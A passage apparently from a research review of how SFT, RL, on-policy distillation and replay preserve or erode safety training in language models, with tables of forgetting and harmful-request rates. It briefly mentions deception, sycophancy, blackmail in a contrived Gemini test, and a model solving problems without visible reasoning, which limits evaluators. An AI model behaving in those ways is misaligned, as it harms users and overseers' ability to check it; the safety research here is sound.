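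The similarity is some of the best evidence on what happens to values during large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). What SFT had established lasted through the rest of post-training, with no sign of a return to the base model's behavior. RL can now take a substantial share of a model's compute, yet in Gemini it added little to the measured safety properties. This is a reason not to treat all post-training as one quantity, since most of the added training may have nothing to do with values.

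The comparison doesn't fully separate SFT from RL. Gemini's SFT data include transcripts written by models, and if those models had gone through RL, SFT could pass on some of RL's effects. The production pipeline may also include safety training that maintains the earlier behaviour, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how well values survive unrelated RL.

OpenAI found that RL on reasoning tasks improved chat behaviour more than alignment documents did, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its models had not been through safety training, so they may have had more room to improve than Gemini did after SFT. There are still too few published results on how large-scale RL affects values to tell which case is typical.

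### What a reward changes in a model

SFT and RL use very different amounts of feedback. In SFT, every token of the model answer is a target. In the simplest form of RL, the update for an answer $y$ is proportional to

$$A(y)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

where one number, $A(y)$, says how much better the answer was than expected and applies to every token. On a 1,000-token answer, a pass-or-fail score supplies at most 0.001 bits per token.

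RL is also on-policy, meaning the model trains on text generated by its current version. SFT may train it on text it would hardly ever have written.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, show why on-policy training tends to change a model less. Suppose the model $p$ already gives a correct answer with probability $a$. Sampling from it and keeping only correct answers gives a new distribution $q(y) = p(y)/a$ over those answers. Its distance from the original model is

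$$D_{\rm KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = -\ln a,$$

and no other distribution that is always correct is closer. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest such distribution its family of models can represent.

For example, suppose a model is right half the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over 1,000 phrasings. Making it always right while keeping all 1,000 phrasings requires a change of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Using SFT to make it always give one of those phrasings, which had a probability of 0.0005 before training, requires 7.6 nats. If the model were right only 0.1% of the time, making it always right would require a change of at least 6.9 nats.

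### Forgetting under the two methods

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured the practical difference in *Retaining by Doing* by training chat models on one task and checking how much performance dropped on others, including mathematics and two safety benchmarks. For SFT, they used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement.

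| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
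| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then scored lower on the new task. Chen and colleagues found that on-policy data accounted for most of RL's advantage. Removing the explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler RL method taught the model less but caused about as little forgetting. SFT on correct answers the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but SFT caused little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A developer may therefore be able to avoid much of the forgetting without running full RL.

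The reason isn't fully settled. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the starting model's. A curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, the size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when its labels were constructed to keep this distance as small as possible. Chen and colleagues report that the link between distance and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments, although they agree that on-policy data matters.

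Neither study measures values separately. Two of the five tests in Chen and colleagues' measure of forgetting concerned safety, but an average near zero could hide a loss on those two. RL can also weaken refusal, as Lu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments showed.

Still, these results suggest that the method of later training strongly affects how much earlier training survives. On-policy RL may be a relatively safe way to add skills after a developer has instilled values. For the same reason, it may be a poor way to introduce a value the model hardly ever expresses.

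### Passing on durable safety

In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own text, as in RL, and gets feedback on every token. Shang and colleagues used it to pass on some of SafeLM's durable safety. Their experiments test whether late training can supply something that previously came from pretraining.

The student model continues prompts taken from SafeLM's safety-pretraining data. It writes two responses of up to 256 tokens to each. At every position, SafeLM assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training loss adds up the differences:

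$$\sum_t D_{\rm KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the student's distribution and $q_t$ is SafeLM's. When both models use the same tokenizer, the loss considers only the student's 16 likeliest tokens. This loss has a weight of 70%, and ordinary instruction training makes up the other 30% to preserve the student's abilities.

The table shows the average success rate of harmful requests before and after one pass through a set of school mathematics problems.

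| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after safety post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| SmolLM2, safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SmolLM2, distilled from a safety-post-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| SmolLM2, distilled on SafeLM's own responses | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SmolLM2, distilled from SafeLM on-policy | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety post-training | 0.5% | 18.7% |
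| Llama-3.2-3B, distilled from SafeLM on-policy | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety post-training | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, distilled from SafeLM on-policy | 0.4% | 11.9% |

All the versions looked safe before the mathematics training. Only combining on-policy text with a safety-pretrained teacher made the safety last noticeably longer. The student trained on SafeLM's own responses started almost as safe as the on-policy student but ended up slightly less safe than the version with ordinary safety post-training. It may never have learned what to do after beginning an unsafe answer, because SafeLM's responses seldom begin that way.

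Distillation closed about 60% of the durability gap for SmolLM2, 47% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 31% for the 8-billion-parameter one, measured by how much each model's success rate rose. This decline could be due to differences in model size, pretraining or tokenizers, so it doesn't show that longer pretraining makes distillation harder. The distilled SmolLM2 also kept its general abilities, averaging 48.2% on four capability tests, compared with 27.4% for SafeLM.

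Shang and colleagues don't state how much text the distillation used, but they show sample responses from as late as step 1,000. If a run lasted 1,000 steps and used as many as 1,000 prompts per step, the student would have written at most 512 million tokens. That is about half a per cent of the more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages used to train SafeLM.

These results are evidence against a limit that no training method can raise. The SmolLM2 students had the same pretraining, but one kept much more of its safety than the others. The results don't show that post-training can create this durability from scratch, because the teacher acquired it in pretraining. However, a developer could pretrain one small model for safety and use it to train others.

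The method also worked across types of model. With SafeLM as the teacher, the success rate of harmful requests to a model that handles both images and text rose from 0% to 8.8% after fine-tuning on science questions, compared with 33.3% for a version with ordinary safety training. In another test, the teacher was one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, which had never learned hazardous biology. After mathematics training, the student's accuracy on biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while that of a model that had gone through standard unlearning rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. Mathematics training is a mild test of whether the knowledge is missing, though. Fine-tuning on biology papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would be a much harder test.

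### Replaying earlier data

Replay, which mixes some of the original value-training data into later training, prevents forgetting more directly. In Minder and colleagues' chemistry experiment, adding safety examples equal to 5% of the new data was enough to preserve refusal and most of the model's values.

The one-weight model helps to explain why so little can be enough. Suppose the old data favours a weight of 1 with curvature $h_{\rm old}$, the new data favours 0 with curvature $h_{\rm new}$, and replay makes up a share $\rho$ of the mixture. Training then settles at

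$$w = \frac{\rho\,h_{\rm old}}{\rho\,h_{\rm old} + (1-\rho)\,h_{\rm new}}.$$

If both curvatures are equal, 5% replay leaves the weight at only 0.05. If the loss on the new data barely depends on this weight, with a curvature a hundredth as large, the same 5% keeps it at 0.84. Chemistry problems probably have little direct bearing on whether a model should refuse to help with a crime, so a little replay is enough to preserve refusal. Preserving it against examples that teach the opposite behaviour would take far more replay.

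Whoever runs the later training has to include the replayed examples. A company can do this in its own pipeline, or in a fine-tuning service where customers upload data but never receive the weights. It can't make someone who downloads an open model do the same, and that person may not have the original examples or may want to remove the safety training. Training on the model's own fresh answers doesn't require the original data, but the later trainer still has to choose to do it. Distilled safety stays in the weights, so it offers some protection without the later trainer's help, although Shang and colleagues found that enough harmful data removed its advantage.

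### Effects that stay narrow

Persistence is of limited use if the model applies a value only in situations like those in its training data. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post on the research plans of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

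Other recent work has found broader effects from small amounts of post-training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in long conversations designed to expose misconduct, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* reports that, after Gemini 3 Flash was trained on documents describing Gemini as having certain traits, chat examples gave it those traits in a form that held up in unfamiliar situations.

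These results don't necessarily contradict Lindsey's remark. The ten problems all had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress and keep improving their methods. Developers may not have a good test for a general commitment to honesty, or may not anticipate the situations in which it will fail.

More post-training data doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, a mathematical study of reasoning models, concludes that SFT works best with a small number of challenging examples, and that too many can damage useful structure learned in pretraining. In its analysis, RL keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks aren't too hard. It is unclear whether these findings apply to values.

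Removing the fine-tuning examples that openly display an undesirable trait doesn't reliably remove the trait from the model. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that this kind of filtering often worked surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines in Gemini include negative emotion, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test.

Checking what a model has learned may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Evaluators who rely on written reasoning would have less evidence of why such a model behaved well, and so less evidence of whether it would behave well in an unfamiliar situation.
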